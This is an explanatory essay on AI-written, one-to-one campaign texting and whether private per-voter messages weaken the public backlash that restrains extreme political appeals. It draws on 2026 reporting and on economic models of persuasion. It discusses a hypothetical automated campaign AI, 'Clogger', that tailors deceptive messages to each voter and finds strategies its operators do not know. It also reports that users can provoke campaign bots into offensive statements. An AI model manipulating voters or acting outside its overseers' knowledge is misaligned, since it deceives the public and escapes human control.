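# One-to-one AI persuasion and the public backlash against extreme political messages

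## What public backlash does, and what changes when each person gets a separate message

In politics, public backlash is the loss of votes, donations, allies or reputation that a sender suffers when people who object to a message learn of it. Fear of backlash gives campaigns a reason to avoid incendiary messages, which stir hostility to a group or an opponent, or take a position most of the electorate would reject. That reason is strongest when everyone hears the same message. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now let a campaign write a different message for each person or hold a different conversation with each, so the people who would object may never hear what the others heard.

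An Ohio advertisement illustrates the older situation. In October 2026 the campaign of Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a television spot in which the birth mother of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, called her daughter a liar and disputed parts of her account of an unstable upbringing. Acton says that her mother's partner sexually abused her when she was a child. The campaign had announced plans to spend $4 million on the spot, according to *Vivek Ramaswamy discontinues attack ad that triggered backlash* (Stevenson, 2026), and senior figures in both parties condemned it, including the sitting Republican governor, Mike DeWine. The campaign pulled it before the end of the month, after a backlash that also included community leaders, according to *Ramaswamy pulls controversial ad featuring opponent Acton's estranged mother* (Associated Press, 2026).

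Suppose a campaign puts the same accusation into text messages. A voter answers a campaign text with a question about Acton, and an LLM replies on the campaign's behalf. After the voter reveals over a few exchanges that she has never trusted Acton, the LLM brings up what the mother said. Her neighbor, who asked about property taxes, gets an answer about property taxes, and Governor DeWine gets no text. This second case is invented, and press accounts of AI texting in 2026 describe much tamer uses, but the software needed to do this is already on sale.

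### The three conditions for backlash

Backlash can occur only if someone who objects sees the message, people can trace it to its sender, and the sender loses something as a result.

The Ohio spot plainly met the first two conditions. Acton's supporters and Republicans who found it distasteful saw it on television, and it came from the candidate's own campaign, so viewers knew whom to blame. The loss is harder to establish. Stevenson mentions a survey suggesting that the episode repelled more voters than it persuaded. Suebsaeng (2026), in *Vivek Ramaswamy Pulls His Disturbing Ad After 'Our Numbers Cratered'*, cites unnamed sources who said Republicans bombarded the campaign with complaints. But Ramaswamy told reporters that the ad "ran to completion", in which case the campaign gave up little airtime, and St. George (2026), in *Republicans split over condemning controversial Ramaswamy ad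 targeting Amy Acton*, found Republicans divided over whether to denounce it.

People can fail to trace a message to its source even when many of them see it. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, a group backed by Elon Musk ran ads and sent texts under the label "Progress 2028" that posed as support for Susan Crawford, the candidate Democrats favored. The messages called her a "progressive champion" who would give criminals second chances. A voter who disliked that and believed the label would have held it against Crawford. Swenson and Bauer (2025) used records to connect the material to the Musk-backed group.

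If fear of backlash restrains campaigns, it probably does so mostly by leading strategists to drop scripts they expect to cause outrage. This effect is hard to observe because those messages are never sent. It also doesn't always work. Suebsaeng reports that Republicans warned Ramaswamy against running the ad, and the campaign ran it anyway. Publicity also lets outsiders check a message's claims. The Ramaswamy campaign shortened the 60-second version of its ad after questions emerged about one of the central assertions. It is hard to see who would have raised those questions about a text on one voter's phone.

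### Four message formats

How many people receive the same words depends on the format.

| Format | Example | Who else has the same words |
|---|---|---|
| One message for all | A television advertisement | Everyone who watches |
| One message per group | An online ad for a narrow set of voters | The rest of the group, and anyone the ad reaches by mistake |
| One generated message per person | A text that an LLM writes from one voter's data | Nobody |
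| A generated conversation | An exchange in which an LLM answers each reply | Nobody, and the sender does not know the words in advance |

Messages made with AI can still be public. Deseret News (2026) described an AI-made video from Ken Paxton's campaign in the Texas Senate primary that showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic candidate. Anyone could watch it and complain, as with the Ohio spot. A sender who wanted to reach only part of such an audience had to use something like a dog whistle, wording that has a second meaning for some listeners and seems harmless to the rest.

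Campaigns send group messages through microtargeting, which means using data about individuals to choose who receives which message. Axios' *How online ad targeting weaponizes political misinformation* (2019) gave the example of an ad for married suburban mothers in three zip codes outside Indianapolis who own SUVs and play tennis. Even in a group that small, everyone gets the same ad, and one of them may well object to it. Tailoring, or changing the content of a message to fit its recipient, was long limited because a person had to write each version. Per-recipient generation removes that limit by using an LLM to write a different message for each person or hold a different conversation with them. It also leaves critics with weaker evidence, because a leaked individual message shows only what the campaign told one person, while a leaked group ad shows what it told thousands.

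In a conversation, the recipient can reveal her views before the sender says anything risky, which isn't possible with a single message, however well tailored. A campaign that wanted to make an incendiary appeal could have its chatbot open with a bland question and make the appeal only to people whose answers suggested they would welcome it. Those answers would be a much more precise guide than data about a voter's age, address and party.

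### How campaign texting with AI works

A campaign picks the people it wants to reach from its voter file, a list of registered voters with their contact details and other information the campaign has gathered about them. For the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts picked voters it had identified as "undecided", Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group was campaigning for the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and hired a firm called Convos to build a chatbot to talk with them.

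The campaign then supplies approved material. Convos takes in candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*; in Wisconsin the material included Taylor's voting history. Vendors usually call this "training" the AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) more informatively describes an LLM of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, "loaded with" the campaign's documents. Tom Carroll, a founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the product differs from such chatbots because it relies only on the client's data. Even if its facts come only from that data, the system almost certainly has to compose its own sentences, because it answers whatever question a voter asks, in any language.

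The next step is to instruct the model how to behave. Convos has its bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, Carroll explained in NPR's July 2026 report *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A rival product, IONCandidate, has the model adopt a "candidate persona" and answer in the candidate's voice, with no manual oversight required, according to an announcement by Subtext, the texting company that helped to build it. This step matters most for incendiary messages because the instructions determine whether the model stays on schools and taxes or looks for a grievance to exploit. Voters see only the resulting replies.

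Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, although Campaigns & Elections describes the Convos agent as sending "starter texts" itself. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as sending. Some states require the first message to say that a bot is involved, and Convos encourages its clients to do so even where the law doesn't require it. The AI takes over when the recipient answers. Carroll promises a reply within 30 seconds, and IONCandidate passes sensitive or complicated conversations to a staff member.

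IONCandidate saves every exchange in the individual voter's file, and the campaign uses the contents to sort voters into new audiences. Convos tells its clients which questions, worries and frustrations come up most often. Other voters and the press don't see these conversations, but the campaign and its vendor can hold a fuller record of them than any canvasser would have brought back.

Many people get the same opening text, or nearly the same one, and any of them can share it. Wisconsin Public Radio quoted one in which the assistant offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The conversation that follows is specific to each voter, and it becomes public only if that voter, the campaign or the vendor releases it.

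### Scale and use in the 2026 midterms

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR in July that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held more than "20,000 to 30,000 conversations". NPR reports that about 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If those rates apply to Vector's messages, between 125,000 and 250,000 people answered. That is far more than the number of conversations, so the firm presumably doesn't count one-word replies and requests to stop as conversations. Between 12,500 and 50,000 people would have exchanged ten or more texts, which is consistent with the firm's count.

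Other reported rates are lower. Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin and heard back from just over 10,000, a little under 1%. Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77% for IONCandidate but got 2% in a fundraising drive of nearly 71,000 texts. Andrew Missey, the other founder of Convos, argued in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that the hard part of sending 100,000 texts was always handling the 20,000 replies. He is right that the labor went into handling replies, but a 20% response rate is well above any in these reports. At present, most people who get this kind of campaign text see only the opening message.

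Nobody has a good count of these campaigns. Convos worked with ten in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, reaching about half that number by July. The reported uses are mostly ordinary canvassing. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that his campaign adopted the chatbots to make people feel listened to. The head of aKillion, the company behind IONCandidate, talks about answering questions on police reform, education and taxes. CBS News also reports that some campaigns try to change voters' minds, as canvassers do.

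These accounts come largely from vendors and from clients willing to be interviewed. A campaign using a chatbot to inflame people probably wouldn't agree to an interview, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that incendiary use is uncommon. Even clients with nothing scandalous to hide prefer to stay quiet, Santalucia said, partly because they do not know how the public will react. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives them some reason to worry. It described campaign outreach to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, varying whether a human or a chatbot would talk to voters and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Respondents in both countries trusted the sponsoring organization less when the outreach used AI, and less when it aimed to persuade. They were judging a description and had not talked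 to a chatbot. Still, a campaign caught making incendiary appeals by chatbot might be criticized for using the chatbot as well as for the appeals.

### The four claims

The argument that AI frees campaigns to send extreme messages rests on four claims. It needs all of them, and each has its critics.

1. Backlash used to cost senders something. A case from 2018 points the other way. Fox News and NBC pulled a Trump-backed ad about a migrant caravan after protests, as Bloomberg reported in *Fox News and NBC Pull Trump-Backed Anti-Migrant Ad Deemed Too Racist* (2018), yet according to Truthdig's *Trump Ad Deemed Too Racist for Fox News, NBC and Facebook* more people had probably seen it by then than would have if it had simply kept running.

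2. Separate messages keep objectors from seeing them. The election-law scholar Michael Pal put the case for this to Canada's Parliament, in testimony available on openparliament.ca: an advertiser who tried to stir up racism during *Hockey Night in Canada* would "get called out on it", because everybody else sees the ad, and a microtargeted message lacks that public element. Baiocco (2021), in *The Truth About Microtargeting And Political Speech*, disagrees, arguing that the internet has enabled more counterspeech than any other medium and that limits on targeting would not produce more. Baiocco had targeted ads in mind, however, and it is harder to answer a conversation that one does not know took place.

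3. Extreme private messages gain the sender enough to be worth sending. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, cast doubt on part of this. In their two survey experiments, highly customized messages and conversations with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*. If that holds in real campaigns, any gain would have to come from the extremity of the message, since the tailoring adds nothing.

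4. Exposure is rare, or the sender can deny responsibility. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might stay unknown until 2027 or later, and Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) describes chatbot conversations in general as private and never audited. A campaign might also blame the model for words that no member of staff wrote. Against this, Axios recalls that Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% and Hillary Clinton's about a "basket of deplorables" were both meant for rooms of friendly donors, and both got out. Chatbots carry a risk that those rooms did not: Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a firm that does texting for progressive groups, warned in the NPR report that people can lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. An opponent with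 a phone could do that on purpose and keep the screenshots.

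## The case that private messages free senders to be extreme

The idea that private channels encourage extremism is older than chatbots, and economists have developed it in some detail. In *Strategic Extremism* (2005), Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro wanted to explain why American parties had moved so far apart on abortion and other religious issues. Standard theory predicted that the parties would instead converge on the median voter, who has half of the electorate to her left and half to her right. A party that moves toward her takes votes from its rival and keeps the voters at its own end of the spectrum, because they have no better alternative.

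They can stay home, though. A party may gain by taking a position that excites its core supporters enough to vote or donate. But the position also gives the other side's supporters a reason to vote against it, and in this model those extra opposing votes are the public backlash. If both sides hear the position equally well, the party loses more than it gains. If its own supporters are more likely to hear it, the party can benefit from moving away from the center.

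### Who hears the platform

In the model, every citizen has an ideal position on a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the median voter sits at 0. Each party chooses a platform on the same line. A share p of the party's supporters and a share q of everyone else see the platform. People who don't see it keep their earlier beliefs about it. Each citizen then works out which party is closer to her and by how much, and she votes only if the difference matters more to her than the trouble of voting. Each party tries to maximize its margin, which is its own votes minus its opponent's.

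"Supporters" here means what the paper calls affiliates, people who have access to the party's messages, for example through a church or a union.

Under Proposition 1, a party with any such supporters stays at the median voter's position only when p equals q or when its supporters' average view matches the electorate's. Under Proposition 2, a party whose supporters are more conservative than other people and better informed about its platform moves to the right, and it moves further right as p rises or q falls. A party of the left moves left in the same way.

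The chance that supporters will abstain does not by itself make a party extreme. If objectors hear everything that supporters hear, the party stays in the middle.

### Finding the best platform

Two simplifying assumptions make the best platform easy to calculate. The first is quadratic loss: a voter's dislike of a platform grows with the square of its distance from her own position. For a voter at x, the benefit of voting for a right-wing party at r over a left-wing party at l is then

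(l − x)² − (r − x)².

The second assumption is that voting costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so the chance that she votes is proportional to the size of the benefit. If the expression is negative, she prefers the left-wing party, and the same rule gives her chance of voting for it. In both cases, her expected contribution to the right-wing party's margin is proportional to the expression.

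The right-wing party controls only its platform, r, and only the people who see r react to it. The party therefore does best by minimizing the average of (r − x)² among those people, where x is each person's ideal position. The mean minimizes the average squared distance, so the best platform is the average ideal position of the people who see it, whatever the opponent's platform is.

Now suppose that ideal positions run evenly from −1 to 1 and that the party's supporters are everyone on the right half. Supporters average 0.5 and everyone else averages −0.5. The audience contains a share p of the first half and a share q of the second, so its average position, and the best platform, is

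0.5(p − q)/(p + q).

| Supporters who see it (p) | Others who see it (q) | Best platform | Gain in margin from moving there, if everyone had expected 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2% of the electorate |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0% of the electorate |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.8% of the electorate |

The paper supplies the formula but not these numbers. The gains also depend on the highest cost of voting, set here at 4, the largest benefit anyone in the example could get from voting. The relative sizes of the gains matter more than their levels. When 60% of the other side hears the platform, taking an extreme position brings little gain. When only 10% hears it, the best platform is four times as extreme and the gain is more than ten times as large.

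The result depends heavily on turnout. Glaeser and colleagues find that the party moves closer to the center as the share of people who always vote grows, and that the extremism disappears if everyone always votes. The argument about votes should therefore have much less force in a country that enforces compulsory voting, though donors there can still choose not to give.

### Evidence from churches

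Churches offer a way to test the model, because a party can speak to a congregation without speaking to the whole country. A group is most useful to a party when it makes up a little under half the population. A very small group has few votes, and a very large one includes too many people the party wants to avoid reaching. In survey data covering nearly 112,000 people in many countries, religion predicted right-wing views most strongly where about 45% of the population attended services at least monthly. The New York Times' *Why are Americans so divided over religious issues?* (2004) gives the example of Minnesota. In the 1970s, when 57% of Minnesotans attended monthly, churchgoers and other people voted alike. By the 1990s, attendance had fallen to about 45%, and roughly 40% of churchgoers voted Republican, compared with 23% of other people.

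This evidence is indirect because nobody recorded what the parties told congregations, and religion and politics could have become linked for other reasons. The turnout figures are also suggestive. Voting among the most religious Americans rose between 1976 and 1984, as the parties moved apart on abortion, although the paper puts the rise at almost five percentage points in one place and seven in another.

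More recent work at least suggests that senders think about exposure. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, in order to limit legal and reputational risks. If those risks depend on who sees the material, the same people should be less careful in a private channel, though the study did not test this.

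Using AI to write a separate message for each recipient would also remove the limit on group size. A campaign that can write to each voter does not need an organization that happens to bring the right people together.

### A separate message for each voter

Glaeser and colleagues did not consider a party that shows every voter a different platform, so the argument below extends their reasoning and is not one of their results.

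If only one person sees a message, the average position of its audience is her own, so the best message for her matches that position. A moderate voter at 0.3 gets a message at 0.3, and an extreme voter at 0.95 gets one at 0.95. In the example above, half of the party's supporters would get a message more extreme than 0.5, the furthest the party would go with a single platform for all of them.

The party also has the most to gain from voters with extreme positions. If a voter would otherwise expect the party to stand at 0, the benefit of telling her exactly what she wants to hear is proportional to the square of her position. A voter at 0.9 is therefore worth 81 times as much effort as a voter at 0.1. To exploit this, a campaign needs to know where each person stands, which a chatbot can find out by asking.

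Under this extension, a right-wing party would send left-wing messages to left-wing voters. If it reached 90% of all voters, its margin would grow by 7.5% of the electorate, but half of that gain would depend on people on the left believing that a right-wing party agreed with them. They would probably doubt it, since even supporters have some reason to doubt a promise that nobody else can hear. If the party writes only to its own side, the gain falls to 3.75%, which is a third more than the best single secret platform would bring. In this example, hiding the message from objectors therefore matters more than tailoring it to each supporter.

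The model is also about positions on an issue, such as a candidate's private promise to deport more people than the electorate would accept. It fits hostility to a group if some voters want more of that hostility than others do, which seems a fair description of some appeals on immigration. But an accusation against an opponent, like the one in the Ohio ad, does not obviously correspond to a position on an issue.

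### When voters expect hidden extremism

The gains in the table exist only because voters expected the party to be at 0. But Glaeser and colleagues assume that in equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, everyone correctly guesses where each party stands, including people who never see its platform.

That reverses the result for the party. In the case where 90% of supporters and 10% of others see a platform of 0.4, the secret move gained the party 2% of the electorate. Once everyone expects 0.4, its margin is 4% of the electorate lower than if it had openly stood at 0. The left-wing voters who never heard the message now turn out against the party anyway. The authors conclude that each party "would prefer to drop its affiliate group", because a party with no private channel can't make secret moves, and voters know that.

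The party can't profitably return to the center while it keeps the private channel. Its supporters would notice the change and lose enthusiasm, but its opponents wouldn't see the new platform and would go on expecting the old one. Both parties end up extreme, each wins as often as before, and the median voter is worse off.

This complication weakens the claim that private messages benefit senders, but not the claim that they free senders to be extreme. Campaigns can get stuck sending extreme private messages that gain them nothing on balance. To escape, a party has to give up the channel in a way voters can see. It can do this with churches by no longer visiting congregations, but it would struggle to show the public that none of its chatbot conversations contains an extreme appeal.

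The authors acknowledge that a private channel can still help a party if some voters have wrong beliefs about it. That may be the usual situation in 2026. Most people have probably never thought about what a campaign's chatbot tells other voters, so an early user could benefit from surprise before voters adjust their expectations. Leaks would reduce that benefit. Glaeser told The New York Times that if private remarks to a religious or feminist group reached the Drudge Report, a news site, within minutes, "It's going to stop people from going to extremes."

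### Different truths for different voters

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) studies a candidate who can tell each group something different but can't lie outright. In the main example, a challenger runs against a status quo at 0. Some voters are slightly to the left, at −0.2, and others are to the right, at 0.4. He needs both groups to win. Only he knows what outcome his victory would bring, and voters consider every outcome from −1 to 1 equally likely. He can describe the outcome as vaguely as he likes, as long as the range he gives contains the truth.

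The candidate can't win with a public message, because any message that wins over the left-hand voters makes the right-hand voters prefer the status quo. In private, he can tell the left-hand voters that the outcome lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right-hand voters that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to win over its audience. Both statements are true whenever the outcome falls between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time, so his chance of winning rises from zero to 30%. If the right-hand voters move out to 0.5, his chance rises to about 34%, because people who are unhappier with the status quo will accept a vaguer promise.

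If a right-hand voter saw the other message, she would learn that the outcome is at most 0.2 and on average −0.1. That average is on the wrong side of the status quo for her, so she would vote against the candidate. His victory depends on her not seeing the message. But neither message is extreme, so Titova's model is a good argument that private channels reward inconsistency and a weaker one that they reward incendiary messages.

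The challenger's win also depends on several conditions. Titova (2024) lists two in an earlier version of *Targeted Advertising in Elections*: information must not pass between voters, and people must vote to express a preference, without working out when their own vote would be decisive. The messages must also contain evidence that voters can check. If they are only cheap talk, meaning claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can verify, private advertising can't win an election that public advertising would lose.

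Finally, only the challenger in this model advertises privately. An earlier model by Schipper and Woo lets both candidates do so. According to the summary by Eldar and Hidir (2025) in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, one of the two candidates gains by telling any given voter the truth about their platform, so she learns all she needs. This reassuring result requires rivals who know each voter's preferences and can reach her. Even then, a rival can only correct a misleading impression about himself or supply evidence that he has.

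### Discouraging the other side

In Eldar and Hidir's own model, a campaign may be better off not writing to its core supporters. A message prompts a voter to think about an issue and discover how she feels. Suppose Lucy leans toward candidate A and Ryan leans toward candidate B, and both are already fairly likely to vote. More thinking could strengthen Lucy's preference or weaken it, but in the paper's example, weakening it lowers her chance of voting for A more than strengthening it raises that chance. On average, the message makes her about 1% less likely to vote for A. It also makes Ryan about 1% less likely to vote for B, so A should write to Ryan and not to Lucy.

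This result depends on how voting costs vary across the population. Using published estimates of those costs, Eldar and Hidir find that the best targets are groups that favor the opponent, some of whose members will lose interest and stay home. Rallying one's own side becomes more attractive as voting costs rise. Glaeser and colleagues assumed evenly spread costs, which removes the effect.

If Eldar and Hidir are right, the best recipient of a private attack on Amy Acton would be someone who leaned toward her. Exposure would then be more likely than in the strategic extremism model, because the campaign would be sending its harshest material to people with some sympathy for her. Eldar and Hidir don't model that risk. They assume that no one is misled and that voters don't punish a campaign for what it says.

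Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what happens as AI makes persuasion cheaper. A ruling elite needs majority support for whatever policy it wants, and it doesn't know what it will want next year. It therefore prefers a public that is split almost evenly, because a small push will then produce a majority for either option. Cheaper persuasion lets it create that split faster. When two rival elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to move opinion somewhere that the other will find costly to reverse, which can reduce polarization. The model explains why an elite might want to keep a country divided, but it defines polarization as an even split between two options, which can occur even when people hold quite mild views. The model also doesn't depend on messages being private.

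### An automated campaign

In a 2023 essay, reprinted by Scientific American as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a machine called Clogger that would do all of this without anyone planning it. Clogger's only objective is to maximize its candidate's chance of winning. An LLM writes messages for each voter and adjusts to that person's replies over the campaign. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, steers it toward whatever has worked before. Its objective doesn't depend on whether the messages are true, and the people running it may not know what strategies it has found.

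Clogger would send extreme messages if they worked, even though it isn't designed to favor them. It might well learn to follow the rule derived above, that each voter should hear her own position, without anyone deciding that it should. A human strategist considering an incendiary script can anticipate bad press, but a system that learns only from recipients' reactions would not account for that risk unless someone built it in.

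Because ballots are secret, Clogger can't observe how anyone voted, so it would have to learn from substitutes such as stated intentions, donations and replies. American voter files do record whether a person voted. A machine trained on those records would be better at getting predictable supporters to the polls, the kind of gain Glaeser and colleagues meant, than at changing minds.

Fung and Lessig also expected competition to make such machines nearly irresistible to campaigns, because if one had Clogger, its opponent would need a "Dogger". Their essay is a thought experiment without data, but parts of it have since come closer to ordinary practice. Campaigns already text voters with chatbots, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that covert influence operations hold such conversations too. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*,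 Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. They report that use of AI-generated content rose and that incumbents used significantly less of it than challengers. None of this evidence shows a system choosing a campaign's strategy.

### What a winner could claim to have won

Fung and Lessig's deeper worry was that the winner of an election decided by Clogger would learn nothing about what voters wanted. Robert Goodin and Michael Saward had made a similar argument about dog whistles in 2005. In *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, Saunders (2020) quotes them at length and applies their reasoning to online ads that only the recipients can see.

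Goodin and Saward distinguish the right to hold office from a mandate, which is the right to carry out a particular policy because voters endorsed it. They imagine a conservative party that sends racists a coded message of encouragement, which its traditional supporters would reject if they understood it. The party wins, but half of its voters wanted the racist policy and half wanted the decent one they thought they were getting. In their view, the party may govern because a majority chose it, but it has no mandate for either policy.

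Saul (2016), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*, thinks this is too lenient on the winner. Many people vote on a single issue. If a party wins them over by telling some that it will ban abortion and others that it won't, it is hard to see what right to govern it has left, because the promise was their only reason for voting for it. Saul seems right about elections in which such voters decide the result. In others, a party can still have one kind of mandate without the other, as Goodin and Saward describe.

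Generating a different message for each recipient makes the problem worse in one respect. A critic can explain a coded phrase's second meaning to everybody, but thousands of private conversations might contain thousands of slightly different promises, which could make it impossible to say what the winning side had voted for. However, this argument applies only to messages that conflict about policy. A campaign that privately stirs up contempt for an opponent without promising anything does not contradict itself.

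In *Dog-whistling and democracy*, Tillyris (2023) argues that not every selective appeal is wrong, since some reach out to people whom politics has excluded. When Barack Obama spoke in 2009 of American dreams "being deferred", black audiences recognized the allusion to the poet Langston Hughes, while others heard a speech about the economy. Tillyris argues that democratic politicians often cannot avoid such signals and that complete candor might be worse. But Obama spoke in public, where anyone could look up his words and dispute them, so this defense doesn't automatically cover messages that outsiders never hear.

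Saunders also doubts that privacy is the whole problem. He imagines a society in which honest parties with equal funding correspond with citizens one at a time and never debate in public. The citizens are informed and vote accordingly, and he thinks this would still be a democracy, if not an ideal one. The arrangement is much like campaigning by chatbot, but Saunders stipulates that the parties act in good faith and that regulators monitor the correspondence. In the 2026 campaigns, the campaign and its vendor held the complete record of the chatbot conversations.

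## The case that private extreme messages are hard to believe

In the strategic extremism model, anyone who sees a party's platform knows where the party really stands, but a voter who gets a private text has only the campaign's word for it. Suppose the text promises that the candidate will deport far more people than he admits in public. He wants her vote whether or not the promise is true, and the same chatbot could be telling her neighbor the opposite. If he made the promise on television, he would lose other people's support, and a candidate who didn't mean it would be less willing to lose them. On this view, public backlash makes an extreme promise convincing, so a campaign that avoids the backlash also loses the credibility.

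### One speaker and two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world is true. Two audiences each choose between two actions, and each wants the action that fits the true state. In the deportation example, the candidate is either a real hardliner (state 1) or a moderate (state 2). One audience favors mass deportation and the other opposes it, and each wants to back him only if he is on its side.

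The candidate's payoffs measure how much better off he is when an audience knows the truth about him than when it believes the opposite. With the audience that favors deportation, the payoff is v1 if he is a hardliner and v2 if he is a moderate. With the audience that opposes it, the corresponding payoffs are w1 and w2. A negative payoff means he does better by fooling that audience.

When he talks privately to the audience that favors deportation, he has a reason to lie unless v1 and v2 are both at least zero. If either is negative, he would make the same claim whichever state was true, so a sensible listener ignores it. The same rule applies to w1 and w2 for the other audience. In public, both audiences hear the same words and his payoffs add up, so he has a reason to lie unless v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both at least zero.

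Take v = (3, −1) and w = (−1, 3).

| Who hears him | Gain from honesty if he is a hardliner | Gain from honesty if he is a moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who favor deportation | 3 | −1 |
| Only those who oppose it | −1 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

A moderate speaking privately to people who favor deportation gains 1 by posing as a hardliner, so they can't tell from the claim whether a speaker really is one. A hardliner speaking privately to people who oppose deportation likewise gains 1 by posing as a moderate. In public, a moderate who posed as a hardliner would gain 1 from supporters of deportation but lose 3 from opponents, so he tells the truth. The hardliner also tells the truth in public, so both audiences can believe what they hear.

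He may still prefer to say nothing. If both audiences would back him without further information, a hardliner keeps the 3 from people who favor deportation and avoids losing 1 from people who oppose it. A moderate also gets 3, and both do better than the 2 they would get by being honest in public. Farrell and Gibbons expect such a speaker to avoid public statements but still make meaningless private ones.

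The example also assumes that support from people who favor deportation is worth 3 to a real hardliner but only 1 to an impostor. This is a demanding assumption, because a vote counts the same for both. If v is (3, −3) and w is (−1, 1), a moderate gains 2 by posing as a hardliner even in public. A candidate who cares only about votes can make a credible public claim only if the two audiences are worth exactly the same to him. Otherwise he sides with the more valuable one, whatever he believes.

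### Discipline and subversion

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. Under full communication, the speaker can be honest with each audience separately and with both together. Under no communication, he can't be honest in any of these settings. The deportation example is a case of mutual discipline, in which neither private claim is credible but the public one is, because the speaker is tempted to tell the two audiences opposite lies.

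In one-sided discipline, a speaker can be honest in private with only one of two audiences, but he values that relationship enough to keep his public statements true. Suppose a company would privately tell investors the truth about its market but would always tell a potential rival that the market is poor. If it cares more about the investors, the rival can learn something from its public statements. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, the result is subversion, in which investors can't trust its public statements, although they could have trusted a private one.

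The most important exception here is subversion, where private talk is more believable than public talk. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if its subject will read it. Similarly, a politician planning a hard fight over a bill might tell a few activists his real position, since misled activists would be no use to him. Subversion is a much less natural fit for a campaign texting people for their votes.

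Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, extended the model to many possible states and actions. They found that a speaker can convey as much in public as he could to a single listener whose bias is the average of the two audiences' biases. Public talk therefore does best when the audiences are far apart but moderate on average, so a candidate loses the most credibility by speaking privately when the electorate is polarized. They also found that a speaker can often convey more by combining public and private messages than with either alone. A candidate might establish in public that he is tough on immigration and give the harsher details in private, but he would then face part of the public backlash.

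### A laboratory test

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students who played for money. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The report went to one receiver for 18 rounds, then to two receivers for the next 20. Each receiver chose between two actions, knowing how the payoffs depended on the coin. The computer reshuffled the groups and roles every round, and everyone saw the true result at the end.

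Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many points the sender gains when the receiver acts on the truth rather than its opposite. The first number is for heads and the second is for tails.

| Case | With receiver 1 | With receiver 2 | In public | True public reports | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 35, 35 | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 10, 10 | 92% | 100% |
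| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 10, 10 | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | −5, −5 | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | −35, −35 | 56% | 50% |

Senders mostly behaved as predicted. Where talk should be meaningless, the predicted rate of truth-telling is 50%, because a meaningless report is right half the time. With the mutual-discipline payoffs, senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% when they faced each receiver alone. The private rounds always came first, so practice may explain a little of the difference, but the difference is probably too large for practice to explain much of it.

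The receivers' behavior is a problem for the credibility argument. In the private versions of the mutual-discipline game, the sender wanted the same action whatever the coin showed, just as a candidate wants a vote whatever he really believes. Receivers should have ignored the reports, but they believed them 81% and 85% of the time. In public, belief rose only to 95% and 92%, and only one of the increases was statistically significant. In private games where the sender plainly profited from their mistakes, receivers believed the reports just 56% and 57% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning over the private rounds, although each private game came up only three times.

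Receivers also made the opposite error of doubting true reports. In the one-sided discipline game, the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's believed the public report only 17% of the time, although 92% of the reports were true. These receivers probably considered their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other receiver kept the sender honest. They made fewer mistakes as the public rounds went on. In a second experiment, also called *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) found that speaking in public disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts.

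The result suggests that people could put a good deal of trust in private promises that deserve little. However, students betting on coin tosses are in a very different situation from voters reading about immigration.

### Proving loyalty by making enemies

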